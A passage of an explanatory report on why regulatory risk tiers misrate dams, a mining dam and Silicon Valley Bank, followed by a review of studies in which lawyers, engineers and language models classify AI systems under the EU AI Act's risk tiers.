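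## Why do disasters come from sites rated low risk?

The fertiliser store in West, Texas, had no risk tier when it exploded because its owner had never reported it. Regulators had rated Ka Loko Dam in Hawaii, Spencer Dam in Nebraska, a mining dam at Brumadinho in Brazil and Silicon Valley Bank in California. Each failed while at least one of its official ratings was too favourable, and these ratings were wrong for different reasons.

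### Two American dams in the wrong class

American regulators sort dams by hazard potential, which means the harm the water would do if the dam gave way. They do not consider how likely the dam is to give way. A crumbling dam above an empty pasture can therefore get a lower hazard rating than a sound one above a town.

Ka Loko Dam, on the island of Kauai, was rated low hazard, meaning that regulators expected no deaths and little economic loss if it failed. It broke just before dawn on 14 March 2006, and almost 400 million gallons of water rushed down a narrow valley to the sea, killing seven people. In *Report of the Independent Civil Investigation of the March 14, 2006, Breach*, Godbey (2007), the lawyer who led the state's official investigation, traced the rating to the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had assigned it while carrying out a 1972 law on dam inspection. The Corps inspected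 all of Hawaii's high-hazard dams, about 60 in total, but not Ka Loko. The state inherited the rating when it took over dam safety in 1987 and never revised it.

After that, the low hazard rating kept inspectors away. When a hurricane hit Kauai in 1992, the Corps looked at Ka Loko from the air, saw no fallen trees and did not visit on foot. From 1993 to 1998, the state paid consultants to inspect only high-hazard reservoirs. State law required every dam to be inspected at least once every five years, whatever its rating, so at least three inspections were due before 2006, but none took place. The state wrote to one of the landowners three times to ask for help arranging a visit. It had the equivalent of only one and a half employees for dam safety, while the professional association of dam regulators recommended six and a half.

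Other officials saw signs of trouble but did not connect them to the dam's class. Engineers working on an irrigation study found water seeping from the base of the dam, and in 1984 they called its structural stability questionable. Environmental inspectors visited the reservoir in 2002 and again a week before the breach. On the second visit they checked only the south and southeast sides, although the dam was on the west side.

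Experts disagree about why the Ka Loko dam broke. Godbey thought the most likely cause was overtopping, in which water runs over the crest and erodes the face of the dam. An emergency spillway normally prevents this by carrying off excess water, but earth from grading work had apparently buried Ka Loko's spillway in about 1997. He did not rule out a leak that eroded the dam from inside. Engineers at the consultancy Exponent concluded instead that the dam had slid on a layer of volcanic material beneath it, which a century of seepage had turned into weak clay. They calculated that water had stopped flowing over the crest days before the breach, and noted that a similar dam downstream had survived being overtopped by a 20-foot wave from Ka Loko.

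The class was wrong whatever made the dam fail, because people were living in the water's path. But how much a higher class would have helped depends on which account is right. Godbey thought trained inspectors would surely have noticed the missing spillway. They would have been much less likely to find the clay, which Exponent's engineers identified with drilling and laboratory tests after the failure. A high class would also have required an emergency plan. If Exponent's chronology is right, water was already running over the crest on 10 or 11 March, and somebody with a plan might have cleared the valley in time.

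The kind of error is also unclear. If the homes were built after the Corps assigned the class, the class was out of date. If people already lived there, either the Corps misapplied its criteria or the criteria were bad. Godbey found no sign that anyone had departed from proper procedure. He recommended reviewing the definitions and updating classifications as circumstances change.

Thirteen years later, a flood full of broken ice destroyed Spencer Dam, on the Niobrara River in Nebraska. A man whose house stood a third of a mile downstream died. According to Nebraska Public Media's *Spencer Dam Owners, Regulators Were "Ignorant" of Ice Risk*, the dam was rated "significant", the second-highest of the state's four classes. That rating meant a failure was expected to cause major damage but no deaths, although a saloon and a campsite for motor homes stood near the man's house.

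The independent panel of engineers that investigated the failure thought Spencer should have been in the high class, and called for better classification of the danger downstream (Baker, Ettema and colleagues, 2020, *Spencer Dam Failure Investigation Report*). A high rating would have required the owner to have an emergency plan and might have required it to make the dam able to pass larger floods, according to the engineering magazine C+S (2020). A plan might have saved the man's life. The dam's operators drove to his house and warned him, and they thought he had understood, but by then water was already coming over the dam. One of the gates had broken about three hours earlier, and a plan could have made that the signal to evacuate.

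iNFOnews reported that the dam's class dated from the 1970s and that nobody had fully re-evaluated it with newer techniques. Nebraska's chief dam safety engineer, Tim Gokie, defended the class by saying that several engineers and organisations had reviewed it over the years and rated the dam anywhere from low to significant. Those reviews show that the state had not forgotten about the dam, but they are weak evidence that the class was right, since reviewers who use the same methods are likely to repeat the same mistake.

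Unlike Ka Loko, Spencer did receive state inspections. The inspection reports did not consider how the dam would perform in an ice run, as the panel noted in a passage quoted in Colorado State University's *Engineering professor investigates Spencer Dam failure to improve dam engineering and safety*. Ice had breached the dam in 1935 and damaged it badly in 1960 and 1966. By 2019 neither the owner nor the regulator knew much about this history, partly because the 1966 ice run had destroyed the records.

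### Brumadinho's two ratings

Brazil gives each mining dam two ratings. The "risk category" reflects how likely the dam is to fail, and the "associated potential damage" reflects how much harm a failure would do. Keeping the ratings separate should make regulators less likely to mistake a dam that is probably sound for one that is harmless.

Dam I at Brumadinho held waste from an iron mine owned by Vale. Officials had rated its potential damage high and its risk category low. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people, according to Por Dentro de Minas' *Barragem em Brumadinho entra em nível 2 de emergência* (2025). The officials seem to have underestimated the likelihood of a collapse, though they were right about its consequences.

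Brazil's mining agency, the ANM, also combined the two ratings into a single letter. Its national register, the *Cadastro Nacional de Barragens* (2016), puts dams with two high ratings in class A and dams with a low risk category and high potential damage in class C. After the disaster, the news outlet Brasil de Fato pointed out that only one mine in Minas Gerais, the state where Brumadinho is, had class A dams in the agency's report for January 2019. An official who worked down the list by letter would have reached Dam I well after that mine, while one who sorted by potential damage would have found it in the top group. Cox's proofs about risk matrices imply that regulators must make the same choice between sorting by a combined rating and sorting by potential damage.

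The low likelihood rating matched the judgment of a German consultancy, TÜV SÜD, which had certified the dam as stable in September 2018, four months before it collapsed. An expert panel that Vale commissioned blamed flow liquefaction, in which waste that has looked solid suddenly flows like a liquid. WISE Uranium Project, a campaigning information service, argues that Vale knew the dam's margin of safety was low. Vale replied that no report or audit had mentioned an imminent risk of collapse, and that Brazilian and foreign specialists had attested to the dam's stability.

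After another dam in the same state collapsed in 2015, the measures taken included more field inspections of 220 others, according to ANM's *Nota Técnica nº 05/2019* (2019). Lack of official attention is therefore not an obvious explanation. The rating method may have been part of the problem. ANM's *Boletim Mensal Janeiro 2023* (2023) reports that 11 dams changed risk category in January 2023, mainly because of new scores for anomalies in their state of repair. If the scores worked in much the same way in 2019, a dam could look well kept and get a good rating while the waste inside it was close to liquefying.

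The companies also supplied most of the facts behind the ratings, and they still do. *Global Benchmarking of Mining Waste Rules* (2025), by the campaign group Earthworks, found no systematic public check on whether the information in Brazil's dam safety database is complete and consistent.

### A bank sorted by size

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits. The next day they asked for another $100 billion, and California closed the bank. The bank's main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), later examined the supervisors' work.

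Tiers for banks depend mainly on size. One group of Federal Reserve examiners handled regional banks, with assets of $10 billion to $100 billion, and another handled larger banks under stricter rules. The dividing line was $50 billion until 2018, when Congress passed a law to lighten regulation. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted banks above the new line into four categories, from Category I for the largest banks to Category IV, which had the mildest rules. It used total assets and four other measures, such as cross-border business and short-term wholesale funding.

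None of these measures captured what brought the bank down. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first bad news, and most worked in the same few industries. By March 2022 the bank also had about 46 per cent of its assets in securities it planned to hold for years, which lost value as interest rates rose. The measure of short-term funding came closest to capturing the danger. The bank passed a $50 billion threshold on that measure in December 2022, but according to the Federal Reserve, an extra liquidity rule would not have applied to it until the fourth quarter of 2023, more than six months after it failed.

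Regulators use size because the failure of a big bank does more harm to everyone else. It is therefore a measure of damage, like a dam's hazard class, and a poor guide to the chance of failure. Marsh (2025), in *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?*, points out that small banks may be more likely to fail than large ones, because their lending depends on one region or one type of borrower. Even so, he thinks that asset thresholds may be the best compromise. He compared the usual definition of a community bank, one with less than $10 billion in assets, with a more elaborate official definition that also looks at the bank's business. The two differed by about 2,000 banks in the 1980s but by only 204 in recent years. (Training compute, the boundary for general-purpose AI models, is also a measure of size.)

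Size was also an incomplete measure of the damage the bank could do. It was far smaller than the banks in Category I, yet its collapse spread fear to other banks. In a letter quoted by The Spokesman-Review, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote that this contagion had consequences for the whole financial system that the tiering framework did not account for.

Within the regional group, examiners planned their work with a risk model called BETR, short for Bank Exams Tailored to Risk. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives the hours that the model recommended:

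| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended hours, all topics | 4,870 | 3,920 |
| of which credit (bad loans) | 3,920 | 2,880 |
| of which liquidity (ability to pay depositors) | 50 | 50 |
| Hours that examiners spent | 7,919 | 6,872 |

The model allocated about 1 per cent of its recommended hours to the weakness that caused the final crisis, and the total hours it recommended fell while the bank grew from almost $70 billion to over $100 billion. One official told the OIG that the Federal Reserve had tested the model only on community banks. Examiners exceeded the recommended hours, but one staff member called the recommendations "a detrimental handcuff".

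In 2020 the Federal Reserve also ranked banks by how badly the pandemic might hurt them. It rated Silicon Valley Bank low risk, since technology firms were suffering less than hotels and restaurants, and examiners cancelled five planned examinations. The rating was reasonable as a measure of pandemic risk, but supervisors used it to decide how urgently the bank needed every kind of examination. The cancellations may not have mattered much, because none of the five examinations was about liquidity or interest rates.

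### Slow movement between tiers

The bank doubled in size twice in a few years, and its supervision changed much more slowly.

| Date | Assets | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2018 | $50 billion | Regional group |
| December 2020 | $113 billion | Still the regional group |
| June 2021 | $161 billion | Moves to the large-bank group |
| December 2021 | $209 billion | New team still recruiting |
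| August 2022 | $211 billion | Team complete; first lower ratings |
| March 2023 | | Bank fails |
| 2024 | | First official stress test due |

The first delay came from how the boundary was defined. A bank moved to a higher tier when its average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion. Averaging prevents one unusual quarter from moving a bank up, and an average is harder to manipulate than the figure for a single day. But this bank was growing so fast that its average lagged far behind its current assets, which were already about 60 per cent above the boundary when the average crossed it.

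Staffing took even longer. The Federal Reserve's San Francisco branch asked for 12 more examiners in March 2021, but the team was not complete until August 2022. Before the move, supervisors had avoided preparing the bank for the stricter rules because they did not want to seem to be applying them early.

Earlier ratings also helped delay a downgrade. In May 2021 the regional examiners gave the bank's liquidity a 1, the best grade on a scale of 1 to 5. That autumn the new team proposed a lower grade. Officials put off the decision for six months to gather more evidence, partly because the team would have been contradicting ratings only four months old. The grade fell to 2 in August 2022 and was still 2 when the bank failed.

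Pedro Batista, a lecturer in banking law, calls such intervals "hidden grace periods" in *When Tailored Bank Supervision Becomes Structured Delay*, posted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in April 2026. He thinks it sensible to supervise a $30 billion bank differently from a global giant, but he objects that a bank can formally enter a stricter tier while that tier's rules, ratings and staff arrive over months or years. The delay does most harm when a bank is growing fast and getting weaker, because managers can keep taking risks in the meantime. Batista wants supervisors to treat rapid growth as a warning and to act more forcefully during a transition, though he does not offer a detailed plan.

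The EU AI Act gives high-risk systems already on the market a longer grace period, which may never end for a private firm's system.

### Did the tiers cause the bank's failure?

The Federal Reserve put part of the blame on the tiers in its own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The review's summary, *Key Takeaways* (2023), says that the 2019 rule lowered the requirements on the bank, and that a broader policy of reducing burdens on banks made supervisors slower to act. It blames the bank's managers first, and concedes that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

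One of the dropped requirements was the full liquidity coverage ratio, which makes a bank hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve estimates that Silicon Valley Bank would have been about $14 billion short of that requirement in February 2023. Customers tried to take out $142 billion in two days, so an extra $14 billion would have covered about a tenth of the withdrawals.

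This calculation leaves out how the bank might have behaved under the older rules. It would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter and face annual official stress tests from 2020, and either might have led its managers to change course in time. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the managers might also have kept the bank's foreign business below the $10 billion threshold for the strictest of those rules.

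The Federal Reserve OIG was more critical of the supervisors. It found that they had examined the bank as often as their manual required and had noticed many of its faults. In March 2019, for example, examiners reported that the bank's funding was concentrated and potentially volatile, yet gave its liquidity the best rating. The OIG identified several occasions when they should have lowered the bank's ratings sooner. It linked the 2018 law to weaker supervision only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

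Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, emphasizes this difference. It argues that if the tiers did harm only below $100 billion, making the rules stricter for all banks above that line would be a serious mistake. The firm is right that the OIG's findings give little support to such a change. But the two reviews overlap more than its argument suggests. Both describe supervision that was too light while the bank was growing and decisions that came too late afterwards. The Federal Reserve's head of supervision wrote that the OIG's findings "reinforce the results of" the earlier review, according to beSpacific, a legal news site.

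The record from 2022 supports the OIG on one point, because the bank was in the higher tier by then and this did not produce quick action. Examiners spent 24,719 hours on the bank that year, and in June the Federal Reserve's own analysts put its parent company on a watch list. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, observes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that whether stricter capital and liquidity rules would have helped remains in dispute.

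### Why a wrong low tier can last

The Ka Loko dam is the clearest example of how a low tier can perpetuate itself. Inspectors stayed away because of the dam's low tier, so they found no faults and had no reason to raise it. Silicon Valley Bank was different. Its examiners had plenty of evidence but were slow to act on it, so more inspections would have helped less there than at the dam.

Ratings that are too high are easier to correct than ratings that are too low, because somebody has a reason to complain. The owner of a dam rated too high pays for inspections and emergency plans and can ask the regulator to look again, while the owner of a dam rated too low saves money. The people downstream would want the low rating raised, but they may not know it exists.

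The same is true of a firm whose AI system is wrongly left out of the high-risk tier. Without the monitoring the tier requires, the people harmed would have to discover the harm and trace it to the system themselves.

Inspecting a site directly can break this circle. In July 2025, ANM inspectors found serious structural faults in another dam at Brumadinho, owned by a different company. Por Dentro de Minas reported that the agency raised the dam to the second-highest emergency level, which requires evacuating the area that rescuers could not reach in time if the dam failed.

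### How much can four disasters prove?

These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often low ratings are wrong. Investigators also select cases by how badly they ended. The *Dam Failure and Incident Investigation Guide* recommends investigating failures that cause deaths, large losses or big evacuations. For the failure of a low-hazard dam, it suggests considering an investigation if there may be valuable lessons. When such a dam fails and floods an empty field, its rating was correct, but the failure is much less likely to be written up.

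Low tiers also hold most sites. In 2018 the United States had more than 91,000 dams, and only about 17 per cent were in the high-hazard class, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Tri-Agency Risk Review* (2020). In Brazil, 326 of the 435 mining dams under the national safety policy were in the low risk category in January 2021 (ANM, 2021).

Even a good rating system will have many of its disasters in the low tier when most sites are in that tier. Suppose 9,000 sites are in the low tier, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster every year, and 1,000 are in the high tier, each with five times that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of disasters is nine in the low tier and five in the high tier. Most of the expected disasters are at sites rated low risk, even though the ratings correctly identify which sites are riskier.

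A single failure is stronger evidence against some ratings than against others. Ka Loko's class was in effect a prediction that nobody would die if the dam broke, and the seven deaths are close to conclusive evidence that it was wrong. One collapse is weaker evidence against a low likelihood rating, because unlikely things happen. If each of Brazil's 326 low-risk dams had a one-in-10,000 chance of collapsing in a given year, there would be a 28 per cent chance of at least one collapse within a decade. The better evidence against Dam I's rating is what engineers knew before it failed. Its builders had raised it by the upstream method, in which each new section of wall rests on waste deposited earlier. The method is cheap but produces fragile dams, and the dam that collapsed in 2015 was built the same way.

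Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. This suggests that the slow reaction to Silicon Valley Bank was not typical. It does not show that size tiers work, because supervisors can foresee a failure without them.

Estimating an error rate requires re-rating sites that have not failed. The American chemical-security programme did this with its new model, and about 3 per cent of the sites it re-rated went from untiered to tiered. The equivalent for dams would be the share of low-hazard dams that move to a higher hazard class when a regulator reviews all of them or a random sample. A count of upgrades would mislead if regulators reviewed only the ratings they already doubted.

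Godbey reports that when the Corps and the state inspected 54 Hawaiian dams after the Ka Loko breach, they found at least one detrimental condition at every dam they visited on Kauai. Neglect was evidently common there and disaster rare, so an inspector could not have told from neglect alone which dam was about to fail. This is part of the reason disasters come from sites rated low risk.

High-risk tiers contain neglected sites too. According to KLKN-TV's *Nebraska dam had history of ice issues before fatal failure*, the Associated Press counted 1,688 high-hazard American dams in poor or unsatisfactory condition, roughly one in nine of the dams in that class. If a state sent its few inspectors to search low-hazard dams for another Ka Loko, they would have less time for these high-hazard dams, which regulators already expect to kill people if they fail.

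## Can people and software put AI systems in the right legal tier?

After the dam and bank failures, investigators could compare the official ratings with what had happened. The EU AI Act has no such record of ratings yet, because providers do not have to classify high-risk systems until December 2027. Researchers have instead asked lawyers, engineers and language models to choose tiers for AI systems based on descriptions. The results show fairly clearly where people have trouble choosing a tier, but are much weaker evidence of how often they would choose the wrong one.

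### Early counts under the draft law

Two German groups sorted AI systems before the Act was final. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, 2023) started with 760 entries from a public database in which companies and researchers describe their own AI projects. They removed duplicates, vague entries and entries that named a technology but no use for it. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar separately classified the remaining systems under the April 2021 draft, then discussed the cases on which they differed.

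About 30 per cent of the systems fell under some rule in the draft, and the rest were low-risk. Some of that 30 per cent would have had only transparency duties, so the high-risk share was probably smaller. Hauer and colleagues also noticed that only the computer scientists recognised some of the high-risk systems, and only the legal scholar recognised others. A firm that leaves classification to one lawyer or one engineer could therefore miss some high-risk systems. In a few cases, the reviewers doubted the draft itself, wondering whether weather forecasting and smart-home systems, which it left unregulated, were really low-risk. If they were not, that would be a rule error, which better reviewers could not have corrected.

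The other group was appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) sorted 106 systems for ordinary company work, such as purchasing, marketing and recruitment, using the three texts that the EU institutions were then negotiating. It classified 19 systems (18 per cent) as high-risk, 44 (42 per cent) as low-risk and one as possibly banned. It could not classify the other 42 (40 per cent), so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

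How hard the systems were to classify depended heavily on the type of work. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were clearly high-risk, and in marketing and sales, 13 of 14 were clearly low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were hard to place, partly because it was unclear whether a company legally required to look for money laundering is acting on behalf of the police. In other areas, it was unclear whether suggesting who should do a job counts as "allocating" tasks, or whether software is a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the software fails.

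appliedAI expected cautious companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk. In its discussions with the European institutions, however, it gathered that most of the unclear cases would probably be low-risk. If both were right, companies would have made many application errors in the cautious direction.

### A quarter of German start-ups

The final Act differs from those drafts, so the more relevant count comes from *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of 628 German AI start-ups by the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe. A language model with web search read what each firm published about its products and listed 2,451 uses. Five other language models then assigned each use a tier by majority vote, and two people reviewed the result.

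The reviewers could not settle on a tier for 69 firms. Of the remaining 559, they judged 142 (25.4 per cent) to be high-risk, 147 (26.3 per cent) to have transparency duties only, and 270 (48.3 per cent) to be low-risk. They found no banned systems. The institute's annex compares these final tiers with the ones the software had proposed:

| Reviewers' final tier | Software: high-risk | Software: transparency duties | Software: low-risk | Total |
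|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| Total | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The software's tier matched the reviewers' tier for 501 firms, or 89.6 per cent, which the institute reports as the software's accuracy. The reviewers corrected the other 58, lowering the tier for all but one. Without these corrections, the institute would have reported that 35 per cent of the firms were high-risk.

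The test could hardly have revealed a high-risk firm that the software missed, so the zeros in the top row are weak evidence that it missed none. The reviewers saw the software's answer before giving their own, and that answer became final unless one of them objected. People who check a suggested answer are more likely to settle on it than people who start from nothing. The institute also rewrote the software's instructions when it noticed kinds of cases that the models mostly got wrong, so some of the test cases may have been ones it had used to improve the software. It chose this light method because it wanted a rough map of the market.

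Taking a vote among five models helps only if they make different mistakes. If each is right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 94 per cent of the time. But all five worked from the same summary of a firm's website, so if the summary left out an important fact, the other four votes added little.

Missing facts are also why many of the 69 firms have no tier. One sold software that predicts how lithium-ion batteries will behave, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function. Another tracked people's movements on video for sports clubs and clinics, and its website did not make clear whether the software could identify those people. The institute gives the similar example of a program that plans shifts, which may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers but can easily be high-risk if it uses employees'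 characteristics.

The unclear share was 11 per cent in this study, compared with 40 per cent in 2023. Some of the improvement may be real, because the final Act is more precise than the drafts. But the samples and methods also differ. In 2023 appliedAI looked for wording that caused doubt. In this study, reviewers who disagreed with the software or each other talked it over and picked the "most reasonable" tier, which could turn a doubtful case into a classified one.

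### Is 25 per cent more than the Commission expected?

In 2021 the European Commission forecast that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes from its own figure of 25.4 per cent that the Commission's range does not apply to German start-ups, and recommends that the EU revisit the forecast.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the Commission's forecast was about applications and the institute counted firms. It gave each firm the tier of its riskiest use, so a start-up with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as high-risk. The average firm had about four uses. If each use had a 7 per cent chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, the share of four-use firms with at least one high-risk use would be

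1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25

which is almost exactly what the institute found. A share of 7 per cent is near the bottom of the Commission's range.

The true share of uses is probably higher than that, because a firm's products tend to be similar, and a company that makes one AI medical device may well make another. The share could range from about 6 per cent, if each of the 142 high-risk firms has only one high-risk use, to about 25 per cent, if all their uses are high-risk and they have as many uses each as the other firms. The software gave every use its own tier, so a count of reviewed uses could be compared directly with the forecast.

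Two differences would remain even with that count. Many AI applications are tools such as spam filters, so start-ups built around AI are not typical of AI applications in general. The institute also did not consider whether the Article 6(3) filter could remove any system from the high-risk tier, so its figure may be too high.

The July 2026 reform could lower it further. The institute finished its work before the reform was final and expected little effect because it understood that only the deadlines would change. The final regulation also narrowed the product route, so some firms the institute counted as high-risk may no longer qualify as high-risk.

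### What practitioners find hard

An AI firm's own staff know facts about its products that outsiders cannot find on a website, but they may not know the law. For *Self-Service or Not?*, researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich built an online questionnaire that leads the user to a tier. They tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven tried it on one of their own AI projects while the researchers watched, and the other 67 used it alone.

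The questionnaire had up to eleven questions, roughly in the order of the law. The first questions were about whether the Act covers the system, whether the system meets the Act's definition of AI, and whether it does anything the Act bans. The next were about product law, the uses listed in Annex III, the conditions of the filter, and profiling. The last were about transparency, such as whether the system interacts directly with people.

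"Safety component" was one of the hardest terms. The Act defines it differently from some of the product laws it refers to, including the EU's machinery regulation. An engineer used to the machinery definition may apply it here and get the wrong tier without noticing. One of the observed projects was software that monitors live video from trains for signs of a fight. Its tier could depend on whether it counts as a safety component.

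The related question about third-party assessment was also difficult. To answer it, a user needs to know which of 20 EU product laws, if any, covers the system and whether that law requires an outside body to assess it. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 said they had trouble with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named this one.

Some mistakes came from the way the questions were phrased. When asked about banned practices, several participants imagined how somebody might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. Others could not say what their project's purpose was because it was unfinished or had many functions. When unsure, participants sometimes gave an answer that might be wrong and carried on.

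The researchers measured difficulty and confidence more than accuracy. They saw people misclassify systems but did not report how often. Ten of the eleven observed participants answered a follow-up survey, and half of them felt confident using the questionnaire without help. Only a quarter agreed that its wording had made the questions hard, but the researchers had sometimes explained it when asked. Confidence would also be a poor measure of accuracy, since the engineer with the wrong definition of a safety component might have been very confident.

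The study is more useful as evidence about what helps people classify AI systems. Participants opened definitions and examples most often. Only six of the 67 looked up an expert's contact details, yet in the survey people rated access to an expert the most helpful kind of support. References to the law itself helped least.

### An experiment with 16 people

The best available accuracy figures for people come from a small experiment at Delft University of Technology. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, recruited 16 people who worked with AI, seven of them with a legal background. Each received the relevant parts of the draft Act and classified four short case descriptions. They then classified four more using a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to one of four tiers.

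The researchers considered four of the experiment's eight cases obvious because the draft Act itself dealt with them. A spam filter, for example, was minimal risk. The other four came from publications that described them as difficult. One was a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to help with their treatment. The researchers measured accuracy only on the obvious cases, since the difficult ones had no agreed answer.

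| Obvious cases classified correctly | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| Other background | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Everyone | 65.6% | 71.9% |

People therefore got about a third of the easy cases wrong when they had only the text. The improvement with the tree is too small to mean much. The percentages correspond to 21 correct answers out of 32 without the tree and 23 out of 32 with it, so each group gained one correct answer. Everybody also used the tree second, after practising on four cases. (The team first published these results in 2023, in Hanif, Constantino and colleagues' *Tough Decisions?*, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. In a thesis on the same experiment, Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, described overall accuracy as low even with the tree.)

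Hanif and colleagues also measured how much people agreed with each other, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). With the tree, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious cases but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on the difficult ones. All four figures are well below 0.67, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

The tree's first question, whether a system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values", may be part of the problem because it invites people to judge the risk for themselves. About half the participants thought that software for recognising patients' emotions would do no such harm and placed it in the limited-risk tier; the rest chose the high-risk tier. Some participants with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited. The Siemens questionnaire asked more directly whether a system's use is on the legal list,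 which should leave less room for such differences.

Real providers may do better than these volunteers, who spent less than two minutes on the average case and had only about a sentence describing it. A firm can take weeks and hire a lawyer. But many real products will resemble the difficult cases more than the spam filter.

### Language models, tier by tier

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) built a larger test for software in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. They had a language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of four tiers. They then had a different model, a fairly small one from the French company Mistral, classify each description using passages from the Act that a search program had selected as relevant.

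| Tier | Descriptions | Share of this tier that the model found | Share correct when the model chose this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited risk | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The first column of percentages is the model's sensitivity for each tier. The model did well on prohibited and high-risk systems, but misclassified about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems, mostly as limited risk. About half of its "limited risk" answers were therefore wrong. When it called a system minimal risk, it was nearly always right.

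Davvetas and colleagues explain that the Act spells out what is prohibited or high-risk but does not clearly define the two lower tiers. A search program can find the passage that bans social scoring, but no passage describes an ordinary stock-control program, so the model is given rules about other systems and may apply one of them. The model's instructions to consider privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties probably made this worse, because almost any system raises one of those concerns.

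The benchmark's answer key also doesn't clearly separate the high-risk and limited-risk tiers. It allows only one tier per system, although a high-risk system can have transparency duties too. It also bases limited risk partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. A model could therefore apply the Act correctly and still be marked wrong.

Confusing these two tiers does little harm, since the usual result would be an unnecessary notice telling users that they are dealing with AI. Missing 12 per cent of the high-risk systems, about ten out of 86, is more serious. Real high-risk systems may also be harder to spot than the ones in the test, because the model that wrote the descriptions was given the Act and used its vocabulary. One describes a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers without their awareness, which is not how a company would describe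 a product it was trying to sell.

We can infer little from these results about the best current models, which are far more capable than the one in this test. Davvetas and colleagues ran the test to demonstrate the benchmark, and they say that legal experts still need to validate their data.

A more recent test used stronger models and better questions, but it covered general knowledge of the Act and only partly the choice of tier. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) used 110 questions, which experts prepared along with criteria for a correct answer. One question concerns a contractor that runs a region's gas supply and adapts a licensed AI system under its own brand. A good answer must point to the rules on critical infrastructure and the article under which a customer can become a provider. In a harder version of the test, a simulated user objected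 that the first answer might contain invented facts, and the assistant had to answer again.

Virgolin and colleagues compared five assistants built for this kind of work, each entered by its developer, with three general-purpose systems. Only two of the five consistently beat the general-purpose systems. A small firm therefore cannot assume that a specialised compliance assistant will be more reliable than an ordinary chatbot with web search. The answer key used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July reform, so an assistant whose answers reflected that reform might have lost marks.

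### Who supplies the right answer?

None of these researchers had a correct answer from a court or regulator for the systems they classified, so they used the best substitute they could find, usually the agreement of reviewers. Hauer and colleagues relied on three reviewers, who reached agreement through discussion where they could. The 89.6 per cent for the start-ups is the share of the software's proposals that two reviewers accepted. In the benchmark, a model was marked correct if it chose the tier that another model had been told to illustrate. The Delft team had the firmest answers, for its four obvious cases, but based them on a draft that has since changed.

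Agreement is still worth measuring, because if trained people given the same facts choose different tiers, at least some of them must be wrong. The low agreement in the Delft experiment is therefore evidence of a problem. High agreement is weaker evidence of correct sorting, since everyone may share the same misreading. For example, in 2023 a group of cautious compliance officers might all have called a bank's software for detecting money laundering high-risk.

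In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the opposite view of a similar case, the accounting firm's system. This resolves one of the doubts appliedAI had listed three years earlier, in the way the EU institutions had indicated. The legal news site datenrecht.ch notes that the guidelines' list of worked examples is explicitly not exhaustive and that the Commission intends to keep updating it. The list is close to what the Siemens researchers had asked for, an official catalogue of classified systems with the reasoning behind each.

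The examples could also give researchers a better, though non-binding, reference for checking classifications, because agreement with the Commission is stronger evidence that a classification is correct than agreement with a colleague. Researchers could count how many of the 42 unclear systems from 2023 the final guidelines resolve. Testing language models would take more care, because a model may have the published examples in its training data and reproduce the answers. To reduce this problem, researchers could change a single fact in an example, such as whether a shift planner uses customer numbers or employees' characteristics, and check whether the model changes the tier when it should.

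Worked examples help most when people know what a system does but disagree about the rule. They would not have helped much with the battery software, because the reviewers did not know whether it performed a safety function, though the firm that makes it presumably does. Studies based on public descriptions may therefore overstate how often providers would be unable to classify their own systems. However, providers also have a financial reason to prefer the lower tier.

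## Which harmful uses of AI have the tiers missed?

The studies tested whether lawyers, engineers and language models could apply the AI Act correctly. But even a correct reading of the Act put some harmful systems in a low tier or left them out of the tiers.

### Nudifiers under the original Act

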